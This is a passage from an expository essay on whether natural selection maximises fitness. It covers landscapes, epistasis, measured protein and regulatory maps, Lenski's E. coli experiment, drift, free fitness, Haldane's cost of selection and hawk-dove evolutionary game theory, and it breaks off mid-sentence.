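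In some models, selection takes the steepest route to higher mean fitness, but only under a particular measure of distance. Consider three asexual types that grow at rates of 3, 2 and 1 and make up 1, 49 and 50 per cent of a population. Measured in ordinary distance, the steepest way to raise mean fitness is to replace the worst type with the best and leave the middle type's share unchanged. Selection instead expands the middle type's share about 16 times as fast as the best type's, because the middle type is so much more common. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, explain that selection in models of this kind raises mean fitness at the greatest possible rate only under a measure that counts a given change in a type's share as larger if the type is rare. The same measure defines the Fisher speed in Baez's theorem. Adapting the measure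 to how populations reproduce makes "steepest" an accurate description of selection, but it doesn't make the population reach the best type any sooner.

### How inheritance limits the climb

The sickle-cell population shows a limit that comes from mating. Let q be the frequency of the sickle allele S, and take the same fitnesses as before: 0.9 with no copies, 1.0 with one and 0.2 with two. Under random mating, these three genotypes make up (1 − q)², 2q(1 − q) and q² of the population, and mean fitness is:

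w̄ = 0.9 + 0.2q − 0.9q²

The graph of mean fitness, w̄, against allele frequency, q, is Wright's landscape for the gene. Its slope is 0.2 − 1.8q, which is zero at q = 1/9, where mean fitness is 0.911. Each generation, q changes by the slope times q(1 − q)/(2w̄), so the population moves uphill from either side and stops at the top.

Mean fitness would be 1.0 if everyone had one copy, but no point on the curve represents such a population, because heterozygous parents produce all three genotypes. At the peak, selection has reached the highest mean fitness that allele frequencies allow, which is well below the 1.0 that the phenotypes would allow.

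When fitness depends on two genes, selection may not bring a population even to a local peak in mean fitness. The statistician P. A. P. Moran showed this in 1964, and *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists the three results: mean fitness does not depend on allele frequencies alone, a population can reach equilibrium where mean fitness is not at a peak or any other stationary point, and mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

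A numerical example has all three properties. One gene has alleles A and a, and another gene on the same chromosome has alleles B and b. Organisms heterozygous for both genes have a fitness of 1.0, those homozygous for both have 0.8, and those heterozygous for only one have 0.4. Half of all chromosomes start out as AB and half as ab. Under random mating, half the organisms have one chromosome of each type and a fitness of 1.0, and the other half have two of the same type and a fitness of 0.8, so mean fitness is 0.90.

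When an organism makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, a process called recombination. Suppose this turns 9 per cent of the chromosomes from AB/ab parents into Ab or aB. Most offspring that inherit one of these are heterozygous for only one of the two genes and do badly. Mean fitness falls to 0.85 in the next generation and eventually to 0.81, where Ab and aB each make up 5 per cent of chromosomes. At that point selection removes the bad combinations as fast as recombination creates them. The population returns to this state after small disturbances, even though the same allele frequencies can give a mean fitness of 0.90. Each allele stays at 50 per cent throughout, so Fisher's partial change is zero in every generation, while the total change is negative until the population settles.

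Selection in this example is very strong. Arnold and colleagues note that the objection loses its force when selection is weak and the genes are not closely linked, and Wright's landscape is then a good approximation. Moran's model refutes MAX-A and MAX-B as general laws but does not show how often real populations violate them.

According to Hammerstein's streetcar theory, however, both populations are only at temporary stops, and new mutations can move them on. In the two-gene example, a chromosomal rearrangement that stopped A and B from separating would spread and bring mean fitness back towards 0.90. In the sickle-cell population, an allele that gave a fitness of 1.0 in any combination would at first increase in frequency by almost 10 per cent per generation, because its carriers' fitness would be that much higher than the average of 0.911.

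As Birch notes, the theorists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman expect populations in a newly colonized habitat to be near a short-term stop, because selection there has not stayed the same long enough to move them past it. So the reply is strongest for old traits in stable surroundings. It also assumes that at each stop some single mutation would be an improvement, and whether one exists depends on how genes interact.

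### Epistasis and ruggedness

Epistasis can keep a population from reaching the fittest genotype. Suppose genotype ab has a fitness of 1.0, Ab and aB have 0.9, and AB has 1.2. If mutations arise one at a time, selection removes each one before the other appears, and a population of ab stays at ab. The change from a to A improves fitness only in organisms that already carry B. Geneticists call this sign epistasis because a mutation's effect changes sign with its genetic background.

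The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model, from 1987, shows how the number of such traps grows with the amount of interaction between genes. A genotype has N genes with two alleles each. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own allele and on the alleles of K other genes. The model draws these contributions at random, and fitness is their average. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* describes the two extremes. With K = 0, each gene has one allele that is better whatever the others are, so there is a single peak and every improvement leads towards it. With K = N − 1, changing one gene alters every contribution, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitnesses.

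At that second extreme, a genotype is a peak if its random fitness value is higher than those of its N neighbours, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). For ten genes, that makes about 93 peaks among 1,024 genotypes. *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens* reports a simulated landscape with N = 10, K = 2 and eight peaks. In these simulations, populations selected for higher fitness did well when K was low and much worse as K rose.

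The model's interactions are random, unlike those in a real protein. There is also reason to expect fewer traps than a drawing of a landscape suggests. Pigliucci cites the argument, from Michael Conrad and later Sergey Gavrilets, that a population stuck in two or three dimensions may have a way out through one of the thousands of others. A genotype is a peak only if every possible mutation lowers its fitness, and experiments have begun to measure how often this happens.

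### Measured landscapes

In *Darwinian evolution can follow only very few mutational paths to fitter proteins*, Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) studied five mutations in a bacterial gene for an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Together, the five make bacteria about 100,000 times as resistant to the drug cefotaxime. They can occur in 120 orders, which pass through 32 combinations. Resistance rises at every step in only 18 of the orders, and many of those 18 are very improbable. Four of the five mutations don't raise resistance in some combinations. This epistasis rules out most of the orders, but selection can still reach the combination of all five through the others.

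Later maps are thousands of times larger. Papkou, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, used gene editing to make more than 260,000 versions of a short stretch of the *Escherichia coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They measured how well bacteria with each version grew in the drug. According to the review *How far can you go*, only 17,774 versions, or 6.8 per cent, were viable. The landscape has 514 peaks, most of them low, but many uphill paths lead to the highest ones. The review also reports that D'Costa and colleagues found extensive epistasis in the same enzyme, but that populations could reach the highest peak from most starting sequences.

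Wagner's finding does not fully apply to the DNA sites where proteins bind to switch genes off. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* maps 17,765 versions of the binding site for one such protein, TetR. Of these, 2,092 (12 per cent) are peaks, meaning they repress the gene more strongly than every neighbour, but only 58 peaks repress it more strongly than the natural site does. About a fifth of simulated populations reached one of these 58 peaks. Most stopped lower down, so "navigable" is a generous description. Height in this map is strength of repression, which equals fitness only if selection favours the strongest possible repression.

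The location of the peaks also matters, because if the highest ones were all in one part of a landscape, most populations would start too far away to reach them. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* finds that the average distance between peaks differs by less than a tenth of a mutation from the average distance between randomly chosen variants. The peaks are scattered, so a population that starts almost anywhere has some nearby.

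Navigability may also depend on how genotypes produce phenotypes. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* simulated populations of RNA molecules evolving under the natural rules for which bases pair and under nine alternatives. Each set of rules had 200 landscapes, with 1,000 starting points on each. Under the natural rules, on average, more than 80 per cent of populations reached the highest fitness. Some of the other rules did much worse.

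These studies count against the assumption that populations get trapped just because a landscape has many peaks. They also make MAX-A less informative, because a population at any one of 514 peaks satisfies a local version of MAX-A, whether that peak is high or low. But the studies cover tiny parts of a genome under a single laboratory condition.

### Fitness gains over 75,000 generations

An experiment with whole organisms shows how long a population can keep climbing. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium with a little glucose, where it grows for six to seven generations. They freeze samples at intervals so they can later revive the ancestor and make it compete with its descendants, which gives them a fixed standard of comparison that wild populations lack. By 2022 the populations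 had reached about 75,000 generations.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations*, analysed the first 50,000 generations of the long-term *E. coli* experiment. By then the bacteria grew about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor in competition with it. Most of the gain came early, but a power law, in which fitness rises ever more slowly without reaching a limit, fits the record better than a curve with a ceiling. Results from the first years had suggested that fitness would level off. A power law fitted to the first 20,000 generations also predicted the later gains accurately, and measurements up to generation 60,000 showed that fitness was still rising.

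*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (Couce, Limdi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of disrupting genes throughout the genomes of the ancestor and its descendants. The proportion of harmful disruptions changed little over 50,000 generations, but highly beneficial ones soon became much rarer. We would expect this pattern in populations approaching a peak, though these have not reached one.

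The experiment is good evidence for MAX-B in a constant, simple environment. It is also evidence against a view Pigliucci finds more biologically sound than optimization, that selection only removes the unfit and takes a population no further than "good enough". Lenski's ancestral strain was already good enough to survive the daily routine, but its descendants kept improving for tens of thousands of generations.

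The populations did not all evolve the same improvements. The medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it and grew much larger. The other 11 had not, despite having the same food source and being under the same selection. When researchers restarted the citrate-using population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from samples taken after generation 20,000, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it possible.

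### Peaks too far away to reach

Lenski's bacteria may just need more time. But the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev argued in 2019 that on some landscapes, even if they never change, no realistic amount of time is enough to reach a local peak, let alone the highest one. If so, a population can fail to reach a peak without ever getting stuck. *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (2019) notes that for more than 80 years biologists had assumed that populations on a fixed landscape would soon reach a local peak.

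A long climb is easy to construct. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) traces many of the known examples to a method by Victor Klee and George Minty that doubles the climb with each new variable. Take three genes with alleles 0 and 1, and let fitness increase along this sequence:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

Each step is a single mutation, and the path visits all eight genotypes, ending at the peak. With a fourth gene, the path can follow the same steps, switch the new gene on and then retrace those steps, with fitness still increasing, for a total of 15 steps. With 100 genes it takes about 10³⁰ steps, more than the number of seconds since the Big Bang. On the three-gene landscape, a population that always took the best available mutation would avoid the detour and reach the peak in one step, because the peak genotype (100) is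 only one mutation away from the starting genotype (000).

In other constructions, the climb can be long whether the population takes the best mutation, a random beneficial one or any other beneficial one. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026), Kaznatcheev and Volgering join copies of a group of eight genes into a chain. From one starting genotype, every uphill path takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Yet the interactions are sparse, and algorithms that can work on the problem as a whole, without having to improve at every step, find the highest peak quickly. These landscapes are hard because each small change must be an improvement.

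Kaznatcheev's more general result applies to every possible method of finding a peak in reasonable time. It assumes that a large class of search problems is hard to solve, which most computer scientists believe but no one has proved. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares a landscape whose peaks are hard to find to a mountain that has become a maze.

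Simple interactions between genes rule out exponentially long climbs. Without sign epistasis, a climb through 100 genes with two alleles each takes at most 100 steps. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, prove that the limit is 5,050 steps if genes interact only in pairs and the lines joining interacting genes never form a loop. With loops, exponentially long climbs become possible even when no gene interacts with more than three others. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, also found that on many landscapes, the time a population takes to find a sequence with a new function is exponential in the sequence's length, even where selection favours sequences over a broad region around the target.

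These results show what can happen on landscapes that mathematicians designed, often from the worst starting point, but not that organisms live on such landscapes. The slow, continuing gains in Lenski's flasks could come from a climb of this kind or from an ordinary peak whose last improvements are small and rare. Even the large laboratory maps are too small to settle the question, because a landscape of nine DNA letters has only 262,144 points and no uphill path on it can be longer than that.

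## Genetic drift and the limits on what selection can achieve

In the moth wood, an average of 60 per cent of dark moths survive to breed, but more or fewer may survive in a given year. Each survivor also passes on one of its two copies of the colour gene at random. Genetic drift is the change in allele frequencies caused by this sampling error. Without selection, the typical change in one generation is the square root of p(1 − p)/2N, where p is the allele's frequency and N is the number of breeding moths. For an allele at 10 per cent, this is 0.2 percentage points among 10,000 moths and 3 percentage points among 50. In real species, N is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. It is usually well below the actual population size.

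### The chance that a mutation spreads

Drift matters most for new mutations, because each begins as a single copy. If one dark moth appears in a wood of pale ones, there is a 40 per cent chance that it dies before breeding and takes D with it. The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived an approximate formula for the probability of fixation, meaning that a new mutation eventually replaces every other version of its gene:

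probability of fixation = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Here s is the proportion by which one copy of the mutation raises fitness (two copies raise it by 2s), and it is negative for a harmful mutation. A mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1/(2N) probability of fixation, because each of the 2N copies of the gene in the population has the same chance of being the ancestor of all later ones.

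| Effect of one copy on fitness | N | Probability of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 100,000 | 0.0198 | 3,960 times |
| +0.01% | 1,000 | 0.00061 | 1.21 times |
| −0.01% | 1,000 | 0.00041 | 0.81 times |
| −0.01% | 100,000 | about 10⁻²¹ | almost zero |

Even in a large population, a mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of fixation, so on average it has to arise about 50 times to become fixed. Most copies are lost early. If each copy leaves a random number of descendants averaging one, about 36.8 per cent leave none in the first generation, and a 1 per cent advantage lowers that only to 36.4 per cent.

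For mutations with small effects, the outcome depends on the population size, N, multiplied by the selection coefficient, s. In a population of 1,000, lowering fitness by 0.01 per cent hardly reduces a mutation's chance of spreading to the whole population, and raising fitness by the same amount hardly improves it. In a population of 100,000, selection almost always removes the harmful mutation. The formula assumes that each mutation spreads or disappears independently of the others. Melissa and colleagues (2022) found that competition between mutations on the same chromosome can greatly alter the mix of neutral and selected variants, in ways that rescaling s does not capture.

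### Neutral and nearly neutral evolution

If neutral mutations arise at a rate μ per copy of a gene, a population produces 2Nμ of them per generation, and each has a 1/(2N) chance of fixation. They therefore accumulate at rate μ, whatever the population's size. In *Evolutionary rate at the molecular level* (1968), Kimura argued that DNA changes too quickly for selection to account for it, so many of the mutations involved "must be neutral ones". This neutral theory concerns DNA sequences and is compatible with selection having shaped eyes and wings. Tomoko Ohta's nearly neutral theory extended it to slightly harmful mutations, which spread in small populations almost as neutral ones do but rarely spread in large ones.

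Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis applies the same reasoning to how far selection can improve a trait. His main example is the mutation rate. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and in 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the rate to zero. A mutator allele raises the mutation rate. According to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, Lynch estimated that selection against such an allele in sexual species roughly equals the fitness lost to the extra mutations it causes in one generation, because recombination soon separates it from older ones. Suppose that a mutator causes one extra mutation in every hundred offspring and that each such mutation reduces fitness by 1 per cent. The mutator's disadvantage is then 0.01 per cent, so selection will eliminate it from a population of 100,000 but not reliably from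 one of 1,000.

The broad pattern fits the hypothesis. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that mutation rates per DNA letter are 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled eukaryotes, which have huge populations, than in vertebrates. But it calls it doubtful that the hypothesis explains differences among mammals. The Atlantic herring has a very large population and a mutation rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ for some less numerous African lake fish. *Moderate nucleotide diversity in the Atlantic herring* notes that the herring's cold water might also explain the difference.

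A rival explanation is that accurate copying takes time and energy, as *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* notes. The mutation rate would then be an optimum under a constraint, whereas on Lynch's account it is the point where improvement stops. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* (2022), microbes that lacked one DNA repair system soon evolved lower mutation rates by other means. This suggests that cells can copy DNA more accurately than they usually do, but does not show whether the benefit would outweigh the extra time and energy.

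Lynch and John Conery made a similar argument about genome size in 2003. An extra stretch of DNA is often slightly harmful because mutations in it can cause damage. Bacterial populations are large enough for selection to remove such stretches, while many remain in animals and plants. On this view, much of the three-billion-letter human genome accumulated because selection was too weak to prevent it.

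### Muller's ratchet and survival of the flattest

In asexual populations, drift can make losses permanent. Suppose that each offspring acquires 0.1 new harmful mutations on average and that each mutation lowers fitness by 1 per cent. In a very large population, selection and mutation balance when a share e^(−0.1/0.01) of organisms, or about one in 22,000, has no harmful mutations. In a population of 100,000, that is four or five organisms. Sooner or later they all die without leaving a mutation-free descendant, and the best remaining organisms have one harmful mutation each. Those organisms are eventually lost in the same way.

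Geneticists call this Muller's ratchet, after Hermann Muller. A sexual population can rebuild a mutation-free genome by recombining two damaged ones, but an asexual population has to wait for a mutation that reverses or makes up for the damage. The ratchet shows that mean fitness can keep falling in a constant environment even where MAX-B is true, because MAX-B concerns only the changes that selection makes.

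Mutation can also drive a population off its highest peak when the population is too large for drift to matter. Suppose one asexual type produces 12 offspring, but every mutation kills it. Another produces 10, but only a fifth of mutations are fatal to it and the rest are harmless. With an average of 0.1 mutations per offspring, the first type leaves 10.9 viable offspring and the second 9.8. With 0.5 mutations, the first leaves 7.3 and the second 9.0, so the second takes over. At high mutation rates, then, a type on a broad, low peak can outcompete one on a narrow, high peak. Claus Wilke and colleagues named this "survival of the flattest" in 2001, after seeing it in self-copying computer programs.

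*Mutation-Selection Balance* shows that, in a class of such models, the mean fitness at equilibrium is the highest available value of fitness minus a "mutational loss" that depends on mutation rates. So these populations maximize something closer to the number of descendants an organism's lineage will have after many generations of mutation than to the number of offspring the organism produces.

### Free fitness

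Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, derive a similar result for drift. They consider populations in which mutations are so rare that all members nearly always have the same genotype. Occasionally a mutant genotype replaces it, and the probabilities of these fixations determine how often a population has each genotype in the long run. If mutation is equally likely in both directions, the probability of a genotype is proportional to its fitness raised to the power 2N.

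Suppose one genotype is the best and 1,000 others are each 0.1 per cent less fit. With N = 1,000, the best is about 7.4 times as likely as any single alternative, but with so many alternatives the population has it only 0.7 per cent of the time. With N = 10,000, the best is nearly 500 million times as likely as any single alternative, and the population almost always has it.

The quantity that reaches a maximum in this long-run state is free fitness:

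free fitness = average log fitness + entropy/(2N)

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over genotypes. It is zero if one genotype is certain and highest if all are equally likely. Iwasa (1988), in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution*, had already proved that free fitness never falls and is greatest at equilibrium. The name comes from free energy in physics. Barton and Coe (2009), in *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, explain that population size acts like the inverse of temperature, so small populations fluctuate more, as hot gases do.

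This restores a version of MAX-A and MAX-B that allows for mutation and drift, but the maximized quantity is free fitness rather than fitness. Suppose many separate populations of 1,000 all start with the best genotype in the example. As they drift away from it, average log fitness falls from 0.001 to almost zero, while free fitness rises from 0.001 to about 0.0035 because entropy grows. Free fitness describes the probabilities for a collection of populations, so the theorem does not guarantee that any single population will improve. The result approaches the original claim about fitness only as N grows and the entropy term shrinks.

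The entropy term matters because good genotypes usually outnumber the best one. In *Mount Fuji's stubby peak*, Kinney (2026) calculated how many genotypes lie just below the top of landscapes with a single peak, including two fitted to measurements of a bacterial DNA switch and a protein. The number rises very rapidly at first as fitness drops from its maximum. Barton and Coe conclude that populations may settle well below a peak for this reason.

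Sella and Hirsh also reject the idea, common in nearly neutral theory, that most substitutions (replacements of one allele by another) are slightly harmful. At equilibrium, beneficial and harmful substitutions are equally frequent. In the table above, with N = 1,000, the beneficial mutation is 1.49 times as likely to become fixed as the harmful one. But the population has the better allele 1.49 times as often as the worse one, so harmful mutations have 1.49 times as many opportunities to arise, and the two effects cancel.

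The theorem holds only if the landscape stays the same. De Vladar and Barton (2011), in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, add that no landscape can represent the changes in a population if fitness depends on frequency, or if recombination or migration is about as strong as selection. Iwasa's proof covers many of these cases, but it replaces log fitness with an "index" that may have no connection with fitness. In those cases it has the same weakness as Baez's theorem, which holds even for populations that are becoming worse adapted.

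The philosopher Jodoin (2014), in *Génétique des populations et mécanique statistique*, objects that population genetics cannot borrow explanations from physics because it has no counterpart to the conservation of energy or to thermal equilibrium. This is a fair warning about the analogy, but the theorem doesn't depend on the analogy, because it follows from the model of mutation, selection and drift.

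### Wright's shifting-balance theory

In Wright's shifting-balance theory, a species consists of many small, partly isolated populations. Drift first carries one of them across a fitness valley. Selection then moves it up a higher peak, and its emigrants spread the better combination of genes to the others.

Wright's formula shows why the populations have to be small. The probability of a state contains the factor w̄^(2N), where w̄ is mean fitness and N is population size. If the valley is 1 per cent less fit than the peak, this factor makes the valley 13 per cent as likely as the peak when N is 100, but only two billionths as likely when N is 1,000. Yet small populations produce few new mutations and fix many harmful ones. They must also be isolated enough to drift apart, but connected enough for the successful population's genes to spread to the rest.

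Fisher and E. B. Ford attacked Wright's theory with field data in 1950. Frank quotes their report that allele frequencies in a wild population had changed from year to year by much more than sampling error could explain. They attributed the changes to varying selection, which affects large populations too. By 1977 Wright had widened the "random drift" phase of the theory to include such changes in selection. The theory still relied on division into many populations, but sampling error became less essential to it. Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli argued in 1997 that hardly any known adaptation requires the full process. The process can happen, but there is little evidence that it is a major cause of adaptation.

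### How much selection can accomplish in a generation

In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes to replace one allele with another. He counted "selective deaths", which are failures to survive or reproduce caused by differences in genotype. In an asexual population, the total is about N × ln(1/p), where N is the population size and p is the new allele's starting frequency. If p is one in 10,000, the total is about 9.2 times the population size. The size of the allele's advantage makes little difference, because stronger selection causes more deaths per generation but over fewer generations.

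Haldane took 30 times the population size as the typical number of selective deaths per substitution in sexual species. He assumed that about 10 per cent of deaths could be selective, which gave one substitution per 300 generations. Kimura's 1968 argument for neutral evolution relied on this limit, because DNA appeared to change much faster. But Haldane had no evidence for the 10 per cent figure, and *Substitution load revisited* argues that a high proportion of deaths can be selective, depending on when selection acts relative to crowding.

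Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, converted Haldane's cost into information. An outcome that would occur by chance one time in 10,000 represents log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, which is Haldane's 9.2 in different units. Kimura estimated that selection accumulates about 0.29 bits per generation, or about 100 million bits since the Cambrian began roughly 500 million years ago.

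As de Vladar and Barton explain, this equivalence between cost and information fails when organisms recombine their genes. Suppose that organisms have one copy each of 10,000 genes, that half the copies of every gene are the better version, and that fitness depends only on the number of better versions. Organisms have 5,000 better versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the top half breed, the average rises by about 40 in one generation, and recombination then produces new combinations for selection to act on. The gain grows with the square root of the number of genes, whereas an asexual population gains at most about one bit per generation. The contrast is largest when the effects of genes add up, and epistasis can reduce it.

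Recombination also raises the amount of information that selection can protect from mutation. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued that mammals, with about one mutation per 100 million DNA letters per generation, could maintain at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. An addendum reports that simulations of sexual populations did not match this limit. The amount of information these populations could maintain seemed to grow with the inverse square of the mutation rate, as theory predicts for some sexual populations, rather than with its inverse.

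Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of different outcomes, compared with the same population without selection. The gain per generation is at most:

k × N × C

C measures how much relative fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction or 2 if selection acts on both parents. With N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could yield 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

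Strong selection is inefficient because much of the variation in fitness affects how fast an allele spreads rather than whether it does. Very weak selection can accumulate up to N bits per unit of C, but selection strong enough to guarantee the fixation of a single new copy accumulates only one bit per unit. In one simulation, a population of 40 organisms with 1,000 genes maintained 88 bits, although selection on each gene was so weak that it accounted for less than a tenth of a bit. Drift dominates at any one gene in such a population, but selection still shifts the trait that all the genes affect far beyond what chance would produce.

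These limits depend on how one measures information. A common shortcut counts the DNA letters that selection now protects from change and allows two bits for each. Peck and Waxman (2025) test this in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, using the most rugged version of the NK model and starting with a random genome of five million letters. The population reaches a local peak after only about 17 beneficial mutations. Every further change is then harmful, so selection protects all five million letters and the shortcut gives ten million bits, even though the sequence is still almost entirely random.

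Even a correct count of bits does not measure improvement. The bound Hledík and colleagues proved also applies when fitness depends on frequency, so a population accumulates information as selfishness spreads, even though its mean fitness falls.

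## When fitness depends on what others do

Rugged landscapes, mutation and drift can all keep a population from reaching the fittest genotype. Under frequency dependence, there may be no single fittest genotype, because a type's fitness changes with how common it and its rivals are. The selfish population in the discussion of Fisher's theorem was a simple case, since selfishness had the same advantage however common it was. More often, a type's advantage changes as it spreads.

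### Hawks and doves

The standard example is the hawk-dove game, which grew out of work on animal fights published in 1973 by John Maynard Smith and George Price (of the Price equation). Two animals compete for a prize that adds 2 units of fitness. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury reduces its fitness by 4 units. A dove only displays, and retreats if attacked. Two hawks are equally likely to win or be injured, so each averages (2 − 4)/2, or −1. Two doves each get the prize half the time.

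| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 1 |

These payoffs are added to the fitness the animals get from the rest of their lives. If a share p of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, hawks average 2 − 3p, doves average 1 − p, and the whole population averages 1 − 2p².

In a population of doves, everyone has an average payoff of 1. A rare hawk gets 2, so hawks spread until they make up half the population, when both types average 0.5. Selection has lowered the mean payoff from 1 to 0.5 solely by changing the proportions of the two types. If the population starts with only hawks, selection moves it to the same mixture and raises the mean from −1 to 0.5. Neither MAX-A nor MAX-B holds here, because the mean is highest when there are no hawks, and a population without hawks is not stable.

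*Evolutionary Game Theory* explains that when the loss from injury is greater than the value of the prize, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by that loss. When the prize is worth more than the loss, hawks take over completely. In an example from *Hawks & Doves*, with a prize of 10 and a loss of 5, their takeover lowers the average payoff from 5 to 2.5.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

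Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, define an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, as one that no mutant strategy can outdo if all members of a population adopt it. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, gives the formal version. Let w(x, y) be the fitness of an individual with strategy x when it meets one with strategy y. Then x* is an ESS if, for every alternative y, one of these conditions holds:

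- w(x*, x*) > w(y, x*)
- w(x*, x*) = w(y, x*) and w(x*, y) > w(y, y)

Either the mutant does worse than a resident against residents, or the two do equally well against residents and the mutant does worse against mutants.

The ESS of the hawk-dove game is to play hawk half the time. Every strategy averages 0.5 against an opponent who does this, so whether a mutant can spread depends on how each strategy does against the mutant. A mutant that plays hawk with probability q averages 1 − 2q² against another such mutant, while the ESS averages 1.5 − 2q. The ESS does better by 2(q − 0.5)², which is positive unless the mutant also plays hawk half the time.

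Both conditions compare individuals that face the same opponents, not whole populations. An ESS is therefore a best reply to itself, so no individual can gain by being the only one to change. A population of doves has twice the average payoff of the ESS but is not stable, because a lone hawk in it would get 2.

Trees that compete for light are in a similar position. Suppose that a tree h metres tall, in a forest with an average height of H metres, produces this many seeds:

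seeds = 200 + 10(h − H) − h²/4

The middle term is the number of seeds a tree gains by being taller than its neighbours, and the last is the number it loses by growing a trunk. A tree produces the most seeds at 20 metres, however tall its neighbours are, and when all the trees are that tall, each produces 100. If all were 2 metres tall, each would produce 199, but a 3-metre tree among them would produce about 208.

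The definition of an ESS does not include genetics. Van Cleve describes proofs by Ilan Eshel, Sabin Lessard and others that partly connect the two. When one gene controls the strategy and mating is random, selection will maintain an ESS if some mixture of the existing alleles can produce it. If no mixture can, the population may settle elsewhere for a while, but the equilibria that resist every further mutation are the ones that produce an ESS. These results support Hammerstein's streetcar theory, but only for populations that reach an equilibrium.

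### Contests with no best type

Some populations have no ESS to settle at. Certain strains of *E. coli* release a toxin that kills sensitive strains. Resistant strains survive the toxin and don't use resources to make it, so they outgrow the producers. But resistance also slows growth, so sensitive strains outgrow resistant ones where there is no toxin. Producers can then spread again by killing the sensitive strains.

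*Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) describes a similar cycle among male side-blotched lizards. Territorial males do better than mate-guarding males when guarding is common. Guarders do better than "sneakers" when sneaking is common, and sneakers do better than territorial males when most males are territorial. As in rock-paper-scissors, no fixed ranking of the types can explain these results.

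### Invasion fitness and branching

Biologists can study such populations without a fixed ranking by asking which mutants can spread among which residents. Invasion fitness is the long-run growth rate of a rare mutant in the environment that the residents create. A resident's own invasion fitness is zero, because a population that persists within limits neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. A mutant with positive invasion fitness can spread.

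Suppose that birds differ in beak size, x, measured from the best size for eating the most common seeds. Without competitors, a type grows at a rate of e^(−x²/8), which is highest at x = 0. Birds with similar beaks compete most, and the strength of competition between sizes x and y is e^(−(y − x)²/2). A population of type x grows until its abundance is e^(−x²/8), so the invasion fitness of a mutant of size y is:

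e^(−y²/8) − e^(−(y − x)²/2) × e^(−x²/8)

| Resident beak size | Mutant beak size | Invasion fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.018 |
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.026 |
| 0 | 0.1 or −0.1 | +0.004 |
| 0 | 1 or −1 | +0.276 |

If the residents have size 1, mutants closer to 0 can spread, and repeated replacements bring the population to 0. At 0, every mutant has higher fitness than the residents because it faces less competition for food. A series of improvements has therefore brought the population to the size with the lowest fitness. If the birds reproduce asexually, the population then splits into a group with larger beaks and a group with smaller ones, which Dieckmann and Ferrière call evolutionary branching.

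On a fixed landscape, selection could not bring a population to a fitness minimum. It can here because the residents' own numbers create the minimum, which is at 0 only when the residents are at 0. The opposite can also happen. In what theorists call a Garden of Eden configuration, a strategy would resist all nearby mutants if the population had it, but a population that starts near it evolves away through small mutations. Whether a strategy is an ESS is therefore a separate question from whether evolution leads to it.

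### The condition for an optimization principle

In some populations, selection maximizes a fixed quantity even though individuals affect one another. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, worked out exactly when this happens. They write ρ(X, E) for the long-run growth rate of strategy X in environment E. The environment is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species.

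An optimization principle is a function ψ that gives each strategy a number, such that evolution maximizes ψ under every constraint on which strategies are available. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that if ψ didn't have to work under every constraint, we could find the ESS by other means and then choose any function that peaks there.

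Metz and colleagues proved that an optimization principle exists if and only if there are functions ψ of the strategy and φ of the environment such that:

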